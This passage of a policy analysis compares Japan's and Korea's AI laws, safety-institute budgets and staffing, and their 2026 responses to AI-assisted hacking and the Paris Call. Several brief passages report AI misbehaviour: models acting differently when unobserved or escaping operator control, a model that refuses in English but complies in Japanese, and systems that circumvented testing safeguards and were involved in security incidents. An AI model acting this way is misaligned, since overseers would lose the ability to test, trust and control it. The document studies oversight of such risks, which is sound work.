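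| Promotion | A headquarters under the prime minister and a basic plan | Training data, data centres, small firms, start-ups and skilled workers |
| Duties on companies | No new binding rules; ministries may request information and give guidance | Risk management for the largest models, rules for "high-impact" uses, labels on AI-made content |
| Penalties | None | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and orders to correct or suspend |

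#### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan came closer to regulating frontier models than the final law suggests. In February 2024, the month its safety institute opened, a project team of the governing party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. The party recommended a minimum of binding law for models that pose extremely high risks. But CSIS doubts that the main aim was to reduce risk in Japan. In its interpretation, which is one scholar's, the party was concerned almost entirely with reputation and wanted to avoid criticism as a country with inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

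The bill that Ishiba's cabinet sent to parliament a year later left these duties out. It was a basic law, a type of Japanese statute that sets policy direction and usually leaves detailed rules to other laws. Under the Act, the government develops guidelines in line with international norms and studies cases where misuse of AI has harmed people's rights. It can then advise the companies involved.

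Yoshinaga argues that advisory guidelines work in Japan because companies that ignore them risk damaging their reputation, losing government support and facing stricter rules later. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines. The argument is plausible for a Japanese bank or carmaker but weaker for developers of frontier models, who are abroad and depend less on the Japanese government's goodwill. Yoshinaga expects, however, that foreign companies could face restrictions too. CSIS points out that guidelines often fail to reach smaller companies and do nothing to stop people who mean harm.

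Japan's light law and voluntary system are ordinary for a country in its position, so they are weak evidence that its government was less worried than others. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer and found that only 22 per cent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

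#### Korea's AI Basic Act

Work on the Korean law began before the summit. The government put it on the agenda in December 2019, and lawmakers introduced a first bill in July 2021. Early on, the science ministry tried to keep a principle of "allow first, regulate later". The National Human Rights Commission objected to the principle in August 2023, but parliament removed it only in 2024. The ministry's approach at home was therefore already permissive when its minister went to Bletchley in November 2023, which strongly supports premise 4.

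Parliament finally passed the law on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching Yoon. By then the text combined industrial support with regulation. Park classifies sixteen of its articles as promoting AI and twelve as regulating it. He reports that officials hinted informally that they had mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion, and had needed the regulatory articles to win over activists and progressive lawmakers. This account is second-hand and comes from a critic of the law, but it matches the ministry's public description of the law as focused on industry.

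Article 32 covers frontier AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report the results to the science minister. Park traces the article to the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and partly to a California bill that the governor vetoed. If Park is right, the summits led Korea to impose a binding duty that neither declaration required.

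The government then wrote the details into a decree. A system is covered only if it meets all three of these conditions, as ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) sets out:

1. Its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

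Only the amount of computation matters in the statute, so the second and third conditions narrow the article and give a developer two more grounds for arguing that it is exempt.

In March 2026 no Korean model met the computing threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that at least two American models did, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations) and xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10<sup>26</sup>). More recent American flagships probably do too, although developers rarely publish the figure. A model must also meet the second condition, which GPT-4.5 might fail now that newer models have overtaken it.

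Korea has therefore placed a duty on American companies and, so far, on none of its own. This did not burden Korean industry, but it risked annoying the United States. American technology companies lobbied on the law, and Park says Seoul weighed their views carefully because of the alliance and possible trade disputes. Keeping the article despite this is modest evidence of conviction, though the mild enforcement weakens it. The ministry promised not to impose fines in the first year, and to investigate only serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. After that, the maximum fine would be trivial for any company able to train a frontier model.

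Most questions about the law have concerned other matters. By September 2026 companies had sent 461 online queries to the ministry's support desk, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling AI-made content, according to the Electronic Times's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Labelling is a remedy for deepfakes, the danger Yoon stressed at the summit.

The law also imposes duties on "high-impact" AI, which means models of any size used in sensitive areas such as medical care, hiring and nuclear power. The ministry has interpreted this category so narrowly that, when the law took effect, the government said no domestic service belonged to it, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The ministry's guidelines also reflect its background in telecommunications, where regulators protect a service's customers. If a company uses AI to choose between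 job applicants, the ministry generally treats the company, not the applicants, as the "user" whom the law protects.

By contrast, the ministry changed little in the frontier rules when it wrote the guidelines, and Park describes the requirements as rigorous. The simplest explanation is that these rules affect only a handful of developers, so Korean companies had almost nothing to gain from weakening them, while they had much to gain from a narrow reading of the high-impact rules.

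Several lawmakers think the law does too little about security. In August 2026, Kim Sung-won and other members of Yoon's former party proposed letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). Since November, the council's policy has been to clarify companies' existing duties before adding new ones, though it would legislate quickly if misuse of AI endangered lives and existing laws could not deal with it.

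Korea's industrial plans may soon bring its own companies under Article 32. At the July meeting, Bae said that each company in the national model project was receiving 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a reasonable round figure, 753 chips would need more than four years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 would need less than four months. If Bae gets the 10,000 chips for a single model, its developer could have to send its safety results to him, the minister who had also supplied the chips.

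## What the budgets show

Korea's government allocated 9.9 trillion won (about $6.7 billion) to AI projects in 2026, nearly triple the previous year's amount, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). When the science ministry planned the country's safety institute in 2024, it expected a staff of about thirty. Data centres cost far more than evaluators, so almost any country with an industrial policy for AI would look careless about safety by this comparison. The contrast is therefore poor evidence that Korea never cared much about AI safety, and a similar contrast for Japan would be poor evidence too.

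Budgets are still some of the better evidence on premise 3, because the thesis defines conviction as a willingness to accept costs. They can show whether each government funded the less visible parts of AI safety, and whether that funding later rose or fell.

### Japan's two budgets a year

Japan's parliament passes an initial budget for each fiscal year, which runs from April to March, and usually a supplementary one some months later. Ministries spend much of the supplementary money in the following year. Most of Japan's recent AI safety funding came through supplementary budgets, so it doesn't appear in the initial ones.

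The totals below come from government summaries of AI spending. The third column gives each summary's heading for safety, trust or governance, and the fourth gives funding for the safety institute alone. Percentages are shares of that row's AI total.

| Fiscal year and budget | All AI | Safety or governance heading | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 initial | ¥117.6bn | No comparable figure | Not itemised |
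| 2024 supplementary | ¥165.3bn | No comparable figure | ¥0.38bn (0.2%) |
| 2025 initial | ¥196.9bn | ¥0.6bn (0.3%) | Not itemised |
| 2025 supplementary | ¥438.0bn | ¥24.0bn (5.5%) | ¥8.8bn (2.0%) |
| 2026 request | ¥188.9bn, plus items with no amount yet | ¥3.6bn (1.9%) | ¥0.68bn, shared with partner bodies |
| 2026 initial | ¥502.7bn | ¥1.1bn (0.2%) | Not itemised |

All the rows are budgets except the 2026 request, which is what ministries asked for in 2025. The table starts in 2024 because neither country had an institute before then.

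"All AI" is a loose category. The Japanese Cabinet Office's total for 2026, in *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, includes supercomputers, new communications networks and ¥6.8 billion of research on unmanned combat vehicles. It leaves out programmes whose AI component the office could not separate, such as support for technology in nursing care. Digital Watch's *Japan to boost spending on semiconductors and AI* puts METI's 2026 budget for chips and AI together at ¥1.23 trillion, nearly four times the year before. That is more than twice the Cabinet Office's figure for AI across the government, because METI's figure includes semiconductor spending, such as ¥150 billion for the chipmaker Rapidus.

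The safety heading is no more stable. Its growth from ¥0.6 billion in the initial budget for 2025 to ¥1.1 billion in 2026 seems to come from reclassification. About ¥0.8 billion of the 2026 figure is for research on making generative models transparent and reliable, and the government's summary for fiscal 2025 put what looks like the same programme under innovation. Without that programme, the heading fell to about ¥0.3 billion. The projects listed under it in 2025 were a study of AI governance, a survey of online disinformation and lessons in digital literacy, which had little to do with frontier risk.

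Officials brought the spending forward by a few months, into the 2025 supplementary budget. After the 2026 request but before the 2026 budget, the government put ¥24 billion under the same kind of heading there, including ¥4.7 billion for the transparency research, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. The drop from ¥3.6 billion in the request to ¥1.1 billion in the final 2026 budget, which looks like an even sharper cut, therefore did not reflect a retreat.

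### The safety share for fiscal 2025

Fiscal 2025 is the best year for working out a ratio because both of its budgets are available.

1. Add the two AI totals: ¥196.9bn + ¥438.0bn = ¥634.9bn.
2. Take the money for the safety institute: ¥8.8bn.
3. Divide the second by the first: 8.8 ÷ 634.9 = 0.0139, or about 1.4%.

The same calculation for fiscal 2024 gives 0.38 ÷ 282.9, or about 0.13%. The institute's share therefore grew roughly tenfold in a year when total AI spending more than doubled. Both shares are minimums, because the institute's ordinary running costs are not itemised and presumably come out of its host agency's grant.

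Counting everything under the safety and governance headings instead raises the 2025 share to 3.9%. The share was 5.5% in the supplementary budget and 0.2% in the 2026 initial budget that immediately followed, so critics and defenders of the government could both cite accurate official figures.

### What chips and models do to the ratio

One project accounts for most of Japan's 2026 total. Chen (2026) reported in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that a consortium led by the technology group SoftBank is to receive ¥387.3 billion this fiscal year, and up to ¥1 trillion over five years, to build a Japanese foundation model. Without that project, the AI total would be ¥115.4 billion and the governance share would rise from 0.2% to almost 1%, even though Japan's spending on safety would be the same.

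Korea's budget is similar. The science ministry has 5.1 trillion won of the 2026 total, and 2.1 trillion of that is for high-performance computing, according to Digital Today (2026). A safety institute needs some computing power but spends mostly on salaries, and a government that doubles the size of a data centre does not need twice as many people to test models.

The ratio still has some meaning, because a country that trains more powerful models has more to test, and Japan and Korea are both paying companies to train them. If their safety spending stayed the same for years while those models approached the frontier, the falling share would be a sign of neglect.

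The institute's budget also leaves out a lot of spending on AI dangers. On 6 November 2026, Japan's government released ¥10 billion from its reserves for cybersecurity, including checks for weaknesses in government systems (News On Japan, *Japan Approves 10 Billion Yen in Emergency Cybersecurity Funding*, 2026). This appears to be the $63 million package that *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) linked to AI-assisted hacking, which is a frontier risk when done on a large scale. The package is larger than the institute's 2025 budget. Korea's government has proposed 70 billion won for 2027 to help small firms respond to AI threats (Money Today, *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government*).

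Other spending is classed as safety but is partly meant to promote industry. The stated goal of METI's plan to strengthen the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (METI, 2026), is to increase private investment in AI. Officials reasoned that companies would hesitate to use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, if nobody could investigate their failures. The plan provides for guides, test datasets and a way to certify AI systems. These could make AI safer, but a government that cared only about industry might also fund them.

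### Japan's promise to double the staff

Staff numbers are a better measure than the share because large chip purchases do not affect them. In December 2025, a draft of Japan's first basic plan on AI called for doubling the institute's staff of roughly thirty "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi set a target of 200, to match Britain.

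The institute's staff had not doubled by the following spring. In January it had twenty dedicated staff, and just over thirty including people who also held other posts, according to *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (Japan AISI, 2026). *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, puts the total at thirty-one in April. Instead of doubling the staff "immediately", the draft's roadmap schedules an increase to sixty people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and a hundred by fiscal 2028. The draft mentions the target of 200 only as the prime minister's instruction, and the roadmap gives no date for it. Japan AISI's July 2026 overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, gives no headcount, so it is unclear how far hiring has progressed since April.

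Some of the reasons for the delay are ordinary. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) cites a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay. The governing party had proposed letting the institute pay more than the civil service does. Ministries can also lend staff, but in January the institute wanted about twenty-five people on loan, and by April the Cabinet Office was trying to arrange thirteen. They were to stay for only one or two years, so they would leave soon after learning the subject.

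The thirteen posts also show what work officials intended. Three were for administration and one was for liaison with foreign institutes. Five were for safety guidelines in fields such as healthcare, robotics and finance, along with data quality and certification. One was for surveying how people misuse AI. The other three covered AI security and national security, the area closest to frontier risk.

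Money has grown much faster than staff. The ¥8.8 billion budgeted in 2025 (about $55 million) is roughly ¥280 million for each of the thirty-one people in post the following April. A team that small has to pass most of the money on to companies and research laboratories, and METI's plan is for the institute to do so. The Cabinet Office found that in the earlier years the institute could not build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself because of its limited staff and budget.

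This assessment gives premise 3 some support for 2024 and most of 2025, when Japan was winning praise for the Hiroshima process. The government spent little on evaluators, although it could have paid for more without restraining any company. Outsiders were unlikely to notice how little it spent.

The December 2025 increase is harder to interpret. Officials justified the extra money partly on the grounds that Japan's institute was far smaller than the British and American ones and had to grow if Japan was to lead in making international rules. Takaichi announced the target of 200 staff at the same meeting where she ordered ministries to arrange an AI summit in Japan as early as possible and promised over ¥1 trillion for AI, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025). This looks a lot like status-seeking, but the governing party's proposal of the same day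 also called for the institute to test frontier models before release and prepare for cyberattacks by AI. The summit alone does not explain the expansion, since Japan could have held it with thirty staff.

### Korea's institute

Korea's totals are less detailed, and the government did not publish them on a single basis.

| Year | Status | All AI | Institute staff | Share if the institute costs ₩30bn |
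|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No comparable total | ₩0.71tn for everyday uses of AI alone | 10 at opening, plus people on loan (plan) | – |
| 2025 | Implied by the 2026 figure | About ₩3.3tn | About 30 (plan) | 0.9% |
| 2026 | Enacted | ₩9.9tn | Unclear | 0.3% |
| 2027 | Proposal | About ₩16.5tn | Unclear | 0.2% |

The 2024 figure comes from Smart City Korea and covers a single programme. The 2027 total is an estimate that two sources support. *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) reported a planned rise of 67%, which would bring the total from 9.9 trillion won to 16.5 trillion. Money Today put the science ministry's AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, or 57% of the government's total, which also implies 16.5 trillion.

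The 4.1 trillion won for AI research in 2027, up 69% from 2026, is the largest item in a programme for ten strategic technologies. President Lee's request for 21.3 trillion won for 2027 also covers the megaprojects, as Financial News reported in *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). Comparing it with the 9.9 trillion won for AI alone in 2026 would therefore overstate the growth.

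In October 2024, Korea's science ministry planned to open the institute with ten people from its host laboratory and others on loan, then hire about twenty more from 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. It is unclear whether the ministry did so, or what the institute's annual budget is. Korea promised less than Japan and may well have kept its promise, but this can't be counted as evidence for either side.

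The last column of the table is therefore an illustration, which assumes thirty staff at a billion won each, about twice what the American institute had per employee in 2024. On that assumption, the Korean institute's share falls from 0.9% to 0.2% in two years even though it loses no evaluators. To reach the 2% that Japan's institute received in the 2025 supplementary budget, it would have needed about 200 billion won in 2026, or more than 6 billion won for each of the thirty planned staff, which is probably more than they could spend well.

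### Comparison with Britain and the United States

Britain is the obvious benchmark. The Cabinet Office's April paper compares its institute with those of Japan and the United States.

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts | More than 200, of whom 90 are specialists | About 30 |
| Date of count | April 2026 | September 2025 | 2024 |
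| Target | 60, then 100 | 300 | 80 |
| Budget | ¥0.38bn (2024 supplementary) | £100m at the start (about ¥20bn) | $10m in 2024 (about ¥1.5bn) |

Britain's institute had more than six times as many staff as Japan's, or about ten times as many counting only Japan's twenty dedicated employees. Britain's starting budget was about fifty times what Japan's institute received in the 2024 supplementary budget, but only a little over twice the ¥8.8 billion it received the year after.

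In October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, Britain announced another £120 million for its institute and £100 million for a laboratory to deal with biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the plan's itemised AI measures at £621 million, two thirds of it for four security programmes.

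The institute's £120 million is 19% of that £621 million. The closest Japanese equivalent is the 2025 supplementary budget, which was also a package of extra money rather than a full year's spending. Japan's institute received 2% of it. Much of the gap arises because Japan's package included ¥360.5 billion for building AI models and infrastructure. Leaving that out raises the Japanese institute's share to 11%, although the British package also included some money for industry. Britain was also responding to the incidents of 2026, which happened after Japan drew up its package. Even allowing for these differences, Britain gives AI security a clearly higher priority than Japan does, but the true gap is much smaller than 19 to 2.

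Japan's institute was closer in size to the American one than the Cabinet Office suggested. The Cabinet Office wrote that Japan was overwhelmingly behind both Britain and the United States in budget and staff, but its own table gives the American institute about thirty people, the same as Japan's. That count was out of date, but even in March 2026 Japan AISI put the American staff at about sixty, only twice its own. The US government helped bring frontier risk into diplomacy, yet its institute started with about thirty people and $10 million, so a small institute is weak evidence that a government lacked conviction. Officials everywhere may simply have been slow to fund a new kind of work.

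### The price of the diplomacy

If Japan had wanted only recognition, it would probably have spent more on meetings than on testing. The cost of continuing the Hiroshima process is a better comparison than the total cost of the 2023 G7 summit, because AI was only a small part of the summit. According to the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry requested ¥300 million for 2026 to cover Friends Group meetings and studies of AI governance abroad. The foreign ministry had about ¥40 million for the process in the 2025 supplementary budget.

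These sums are close to the ¥380 million that the institute received in the 2024 supplementary budget, so Japan was then spending roughly as much on diplomacy about trustworthy AI as on extra funding for the institute meant to check it. A year later, the institute received more than twenty times as much as the two diplomatic items could have cost together. This increase does not rule out status as a motive, because the institute also brings prestige, but meetings would have been a much cheaper way to gain prestige.

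The cost of the Seoul summit is unclear. The leaders met by video link, so most of the expense would have come from the ministers' meeting and the forum on the second day. The summit could easily have cost more than the first-year budget of an institute with ten permanent staff, but that would not mean much, because a country pays for a summit once and for an institute every year.

### Three ways for a share to fall

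Suppose a government spends 1,000 on AI, of which 10 is for safety. Its safety share can halve in three quite different ways.

| | Safety | All AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Safety cut | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Safety flat, promotion growing | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Both growing | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |

Only the first case is a cut in safety spending. The second may reflect neglect, or the institute may already have had enough money for its work. In the third, the government has doubled its safety budget, but a critic who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that it had lost interest.

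Japan's spending fits the third pattern, except that the institute's share rose in 2025 instead of falling. Its staffing fitted the second pattern until at least April 2026, because the institute still had about thirty people while the AI budget grew. Korea fits the second or third pattern, depending on whether the science ministry hired the twenty people it planned to. The 70 billion won proposed for small firms would put Korea in the third if parliament approves it and if defence against AI-assisted attacks counts as safety spending.

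Neither country shows the first pattern so far, but Japan soon might. The ¥8.8 billion was a single payment from a supplementary budget, and in April officials were still working out how to give the institute stable funding, partly because the law would have to change before the Cabinet Office could share responsibility for the institute. If the next supplementary budget does not repeat the payment, Japan's recorded safety spending will drop steeply, possibly in the same year that the institute finally reaches sixty staff.

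## Evidence that frontier risk was taken seriously

The safety institutes' technical work is some of the best evidence against premise 3, the claim that neither government had much conviction about frontier risk. Few foreigners read the institutes' test reports, so an official who only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to pay for any. The other good evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos made AI-assisted hacking a practical problem for both governments.

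### The Japanese institute's technical work

Testing for frontier risk means checking whether a model can do something very harmful. Evaluators might give a model a replica of a company's network and see whether it can break in, or test whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. A guide that helps a hospital choose an AI product does not address frontier risk, though it may well prevent more harm this year.

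Most of Japan AISI's work is of the hospital kind. Its March 2026 status report lists about twenty main activities, mostly from the previous year. The table sorts the most important ones by how closely they relate to frontier risk.

| Activity | Intended users | Connection with frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test exercises with foreign institutes | Other evaluators | Develops methods that frontier testing needs |
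| Memorandum with Anthropic, October 2025 | The institute | Gives it contact with a frontier developer |
| Catalogue of known attacks on AI systems | Security specialists | Slight: covers attacks on AI, not attacks by AI |
| Guide to responding to AI incidents | Companies | Slight |
| Free evaluation software, September 2025 | Companies | Slight |
| Manuals for chief AI officers | Company managers | None |
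| Working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and certification | Companies | None |

The network of institutes that leaders endorsed at Seoul runs the joint exercises. Its members first met in November 2024 and had met five times by February 2026. In the second exercise, they worked on how to evaluate models across languages, which matters for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Japanese. The third exercise covered AI agents and included cybersecurity tasks, which are closer to frontier risk. Korea's institute joined both. But the members mainly wanted to improve their methods and were not trying to establish how dangerous any particular model was.

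The memorandum with Anthropic could prove more important. The institute signed it on 29 October 2025, before Mythos, and describes it as cooperation towards a trusted AI ecosystem. That falls well short of a promise to let Japanese evaluators test models before release.

The institute's security work has mostly concerned attacks on AI systems. Its catalogue describes such attacks, and the experts it convened four times between February 2025 and January 2026 discussed how to protect AI systems and the services that contain them. A bank needs this advice if it installs a chatbot that strangers might manipulate, but Mythos posed a different danger. Strangers with such a model could find flaws in the bank's own software, and the bank would need different advice to defend against that.

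None of the listed projects is described as a test of whether a model can help to make a weapon or escape its operators' control. The institute's small staff and distance from frontier developers only partly explain this, because anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights and test it without asking permission. In March 2026 the institute still listed in-house evaluation as a capability to develop. It also suggested that users find safety easier to understand when it comes with practical applications than when specialists are "just digging deeper".

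Even the institute's definition of AI safety suggests a focus on everyday use. It covers safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and lists physical, psychological and economic risks. An AI-assisted epidemic would count as a physical risk, but someone who had such risks in mind would probably have mentioned them. In its first two years, then, the institute seems to have been a sincere and fairly busy adviser to Japanese business that did a little work on frontier methods abroad. This supports premise 3 more than it undermines it.

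### The Korean institute's technical work

The Korean institute's structure gives frontier risk a clearer place. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists three sections. One handles policy and international collaboration, including the response to AI risks in national security. Another identifies and classifies risks, evaluates AI and builds the infrastructure for doing so. The third does fundamental research.

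The organisation chart assigns national security to the group that analyses global trends and talks to foreign institutes, not to the group that runs evaluations. This could mean that the institute studies national security risks mainly by reading about them. It may also mean nothing, since the institute is small and the two groups presumably talk to each other. The chart shows only what managers assigned, and staff may have done more or less than that.

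Korea's most concrete publicly known work on frontier risk is legal. The institute began drafting the guideline on safety duties for the largest models in January 2025, after foreign attention had moved on from the Seoul summit and while Yoon was suspended from office. A government interested only in the summit could have dropped the subject by then, so the drafting is modest evidence against premise 3 for Korea. The strength of that evidence depends on whether staff can check what developers report, and writing a guideline does not require that ability.

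### Japan's response to Claude Mythos

Japan adopted its first national AI plan in December 2025 and began revising it within six months. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a summary of Jiji's reporting, the June 2026 draft revision emphasized the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Mythos in mind. Officials proposed working more closely with foreign governments and AI developers to counter such misuse.

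The finished version, the Government of Japan's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is dated 14 July. It contains several measures directed at frontier risk:

- Ministries will use highly capable models to look for weaknesses in critical government systems. A cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield also provides for warnings to infrastructure operators, starting with sectors such as finance.
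- The safety institute will evaluate frontier models "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security", and will assess how good they are at hacking.
- Ministries will set up a way for the institute's results to lead to changes in rules and guidelines.
- The police will lead the response to AI-assisted crime and terrorism, including terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
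- The government will keep its AI law under review as frontier models improve.

The institute's new task is the biggest change, because until then its main work had been guidance for companies. If the evaluations go ahead, Japan will be paying for expensive, technical work that foreigners mostly won't see. The link to rules also matters, because a government can publish an alarming test result and do nothing, a problem officials have at least recognised.

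Cyberattacks receive far more detail than any other frontier risk. The item on terrorism names weapons of mass destruction, but its only example of a measure is better handling of cyber incidents. In the governance chapter, officials warn of large failures caused by chains of malfunctions and want control functions designed into models, but they do not mention models that evade human control. So in July 2026 the government took cyberattacks seriously, a risk that had just become visible, and offered much less on the other frontier risks.

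The Japanese government also had practical reasons to act. By its own count, 180,000 government employees had access to its in-house AI service, and it was planning to introduce agents that carry out tasks on their own. A government that depends on AI this much has good reason to want it secure, whether or not it worries about catastrophe. Its AI plan still aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and three of the plan's four main policies are about using AI, building it and adapting society to it.

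Officials introduced their promise to lead discussions of frontier AI by citing growing concern "worldwide", much as METI had cited growing international interest to justify the safety institute in 2024. But elsewhere in the same chapter, they write that cyber threats are already materialising and that stronger defence is indispensable. This reason is based on the danger itself and would make sense even if no other country were paying attention.

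YATA-Shield is evidence about Japan's attitude to AI, even though defending against hackers is an ordinary duty of government. Large AI-assisted cyberattacks are a frontier risk, and Japan accepted costs to reduce them, including November's emergency funding. Although it did not accept slower adoption of AI, premise 3 is no longer true of Japan in 2026 as far as hacking is concerned.

### The summit Japan wants to host

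Prime Minister Takaichi has linked these worries to a wish for another summit. On 19 December 2025, according to Jiji Press, she told officials to arrange a meeting in Japan where governments and researchers would discuss AI's risks. At the same session she said that "AI will dictate our national power" and called for a "counteroffensive" with the private sector.

Japan's government has described the summit's purpose differently on different occasions. In its July plan, it listed the summit under cooperation with South-East Asia and other developing regions, as a way to help countries create trustworthy AI together and to let Japan lead a model of international coordination. Four months later, in a video address to the Paris meeting, Takaichi connected the summit with a "free and open Indo-Pacific", Japan's long-standing policy of keeping the region's trade and sea lanes open under agreed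 rules, which many see as a response to China. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* reports that Takaichi also said in the address that the effects of frontier AI cross borders and that governments should help innovation while dealing with its risks.

Prime Minister Takaichi's short speech is the clearest case in either country of concern and ambition appearing together. She warned of cyberattacks and loss of control, and asked for Japan to host an international meeting. The two motives are compatible, since risks that cross borders need an international meeting and some country has to host it. They are also hard to tell apart, because a prime minister who only wanted prestige for Japan would probably say the same thing to an audience that had gathered to talk about AI security.

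The agenda would be better evidence of motive. A host that feared losing control of AI would want a specific outcome, such as an agreement on when developers must stop training a model, while a host seeking status would care more that leaders attended and that the declaration had a Japanese name. The Japanese government explained in December, July and November why it wanted to lead, but it mentioned no outcome like that agreement. Governments often settle such aims late, so this is only weak evidence that Japan was seeking status.

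The one real difference from Kishida is that Takaichi named frontier risks, while he had kept to disinformation even at the Seoul summit, where he had a similar opportunity. Models had become much more capable by the time she spoke, and the Paris meeting was more narrowly about security, so the change could reflect either the new capabilities or the different audience. The spending and new evaluation tasks of the preceding months make it more likely that the concern about hacking was sincere. No comparable action supports the statements about loss of control.

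### The Paris Call

The meeting Takaichi addressed took place at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference. President Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration signed by governments and companies.

The signatories make three promises, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out in full:

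1. **Evaluation.** They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It will concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and risks from autonomous or misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend), "including loss of control". They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and will build in ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments accept that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage.
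3. **Warning.** Companies and governments will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer secure channels to whistleblowers.

The promises are not binding. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate", and nobody agreed on what level of risk would be too high. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak.

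Seven weeks earlier, other leaders had asked for more. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of twenty-one countries and the European Commission backed the appeal, which called for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The Paris signatories cited it as part of the groundwork for their own text but repeated neither proposal.

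#### Who signed

The published lists of signatories disagree about Japan.

| List | Governments | Japan | Sakana AI, a Tokyo company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | No | Yes |
| The Next Web, evening of 10 November | The same six | No | Yes |
| The Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Yes | No |

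Ziegler (2026) reported on a German news site on 11 November that Takaichi had called for more AI safety but had not signed the final document (*Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*).

Japan most likely added its name after the first list went out. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes a note under the shorter list that the declaration was open to new endorsements and still being updated. The wording also suggests an earlier draft, since the Canadian text calls for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The Next Web published its list some hours after the Dutch government published the longer one, but probably took it from the first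 version.

The Dutch list unexpectedly leaves out Sakana AI. The company may have withdrawn, or a clerk may have confused a Japanese company with the Japanese state. But that mistake would not explain why Britain and Sierra Leone appeared at the same time, and the Dutch foreign ministry had good reason to get the list right because it represents one of the signatories. Japan therefore very probably signed, though a statement from the Japanese government would be better evidence.

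Korea is not on any of these lists, but its absence would be informative only if Macron had invited Lee to sign and Lee had refused. It is unclear whether Korea received an invitation or took part in the discussions. Only nine governments signed. Germany and Italy are also missing, and the United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to the discussions but did not sign. The signatories praise the company commitments made at Seoul, so Korea still got some credit.

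Japan's signature is stronger evidence that it took frontier risk seriously than the one it gave at Bletchley, because this time most governments did not sign. It is still weak evidence, because every measure that would restrain a frontier developer falls on companies outside Japan. The signatories also name the Hiroshima process first among the efforts they are building on, so anyone seeking recognition for Japan would have been glad to sign.

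Tokyo would have to do some work to keep these promises, though. Its institute would have to run tests in order to publish comparable results. Japan's AI law has no rules on liability for large-scale damage or on whistleblowers, so the government would have to show that other laws cover these issues or write new ones. If it does these things over the next year or two, when Paris is no longer in the news, that will be much stronger evidence of conviction than the signature.

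### Korea's response in 2026

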